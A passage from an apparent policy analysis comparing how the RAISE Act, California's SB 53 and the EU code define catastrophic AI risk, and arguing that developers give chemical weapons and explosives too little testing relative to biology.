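| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Creating or using them | Only if AI acts without meaningful human intervention | Only if AI itself commits the crime |
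| EU code | No fixed number | Lower barriers for attackers, or greater impact | Large, sophisticated attacks | Not on the list of specified risks |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that made it similar to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

SB 53's definition would not cover a person who killed 60 people with an ordinary bomb built on a chatbot's advice. The death toll would be high enough, but the bomb isn't a CBRN weapon and the model didn't act on its own. The definition would apply if the same person killed 60 people with a chemical weapon after getting expert-level help from the model. It seems to exclude a human hacker who follows a chatbot's instructions, as the participants in RAND's trial did, but it could include an unsupervised agent that carries out the same attack.

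SB 53 also addresses the baseline, and does so better than some of the companies. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of large, general-purpose model behind modern chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website to show that information is already available, but not another model such as Kimi K3. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model organises public facts into a plan or works out why an experiment failed, because a textbook might contain each fact but not that particular help.

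The EU code names four risks that developers must always assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the code and California's law, lists them as cybersecurity, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers that sign the code also have to look for other large-scale risks to public safety. Explosives could in principle be among these, but a developer would have to decide to include them.

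Chemical weapons could get less attention in future laws. In a framework for US legislation published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The list omits chemical weapons, even though Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for them. It includes cyber operations, for which the policy has no threshold. Anthropic describes the four as the risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

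### Biology first, or the likelier weapons?

Anthropic's February risk report explains why the company puts biology ahead of chemistry. A pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill so many people that the expected harm is large even if very few attackers try. AI could also remove some of the obstacles that have held those attackers back, so more of the harm would be due to AI. A chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to step in.

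Anthropic adds that defences against these weapons are hard to build and that an attack might come without warning. It argues that the less warning a threat gives, the more sense it makes to concentrate on prevention. This part of the case is persuasive, because a company that waits for evidence from real attacks before it filters biology questions could end up acting only after an epidemic has begun.

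Another of Anthropic's criteria, however, gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. Biological attacks have so far been rare and done limited harm, so biology's top ranking depends heavily on that exception. Anthropic's reason is that AI can supply missing knowledge and skill, a claim the laboratory trials have so far only partly supported.

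The first argument for paying more attention to chemical weapons and explosives is how often people use them. Tech Against Terrorism argues that government reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. It wants developers to test separately for terrorist misuse before release, and to train models to refuse requests about less recognisable threats too. This might help with improvised chemical weapons. Every major policy covers chemical weapons, but the models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark refused requests about improvised ones far less often than requests about explosives.

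The more common types of attack could also provide an early warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that when a company runs a model on its own servers, small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract notice before large-scale misuse does, and the company can then withdraw the model. Binder's data include about 237 chemical attacks and attempts between 1990 and mid-2024, or about seven a year, and 28 biological ones, or less than one a year. If AI doubled the annual number of chemical cases, a single year with 14 would be hard to dismiss as chance. Equally strong evidence of a doubling in biological cases would take more than eight years to collect.

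This warning system has limits. A rise in chemical attacks could have causes other than AI. To tell, investigators would need to record what help each attacker had, which they seldom do now. AI might also become more useful for biological weapons but not for simple poisons, in which case the number of chemical attacks would stay flat while the biological risk grew. And a company can't withdraw an open-weight model after a warning.

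Anthropic and its critics both rely partly on the fact that chemical attacks tend to be small, numerous and visible. Anthropic treats this as a reason to worry about them less, but it also makes them a good place to look for the first signs that AI is helping attackers. Both views can be right, because deciding which models to release is a separate job from monitoring how people use them. A biological attack could harm millions of people in the worst case, which is a good reason to set the strictest release conditions for biology, but not to test for chemical misuse with only a multiple-choice quiz or to have no release test for explosives, when a benchmark with a web-search comparison costs far less than a laboratory trial.
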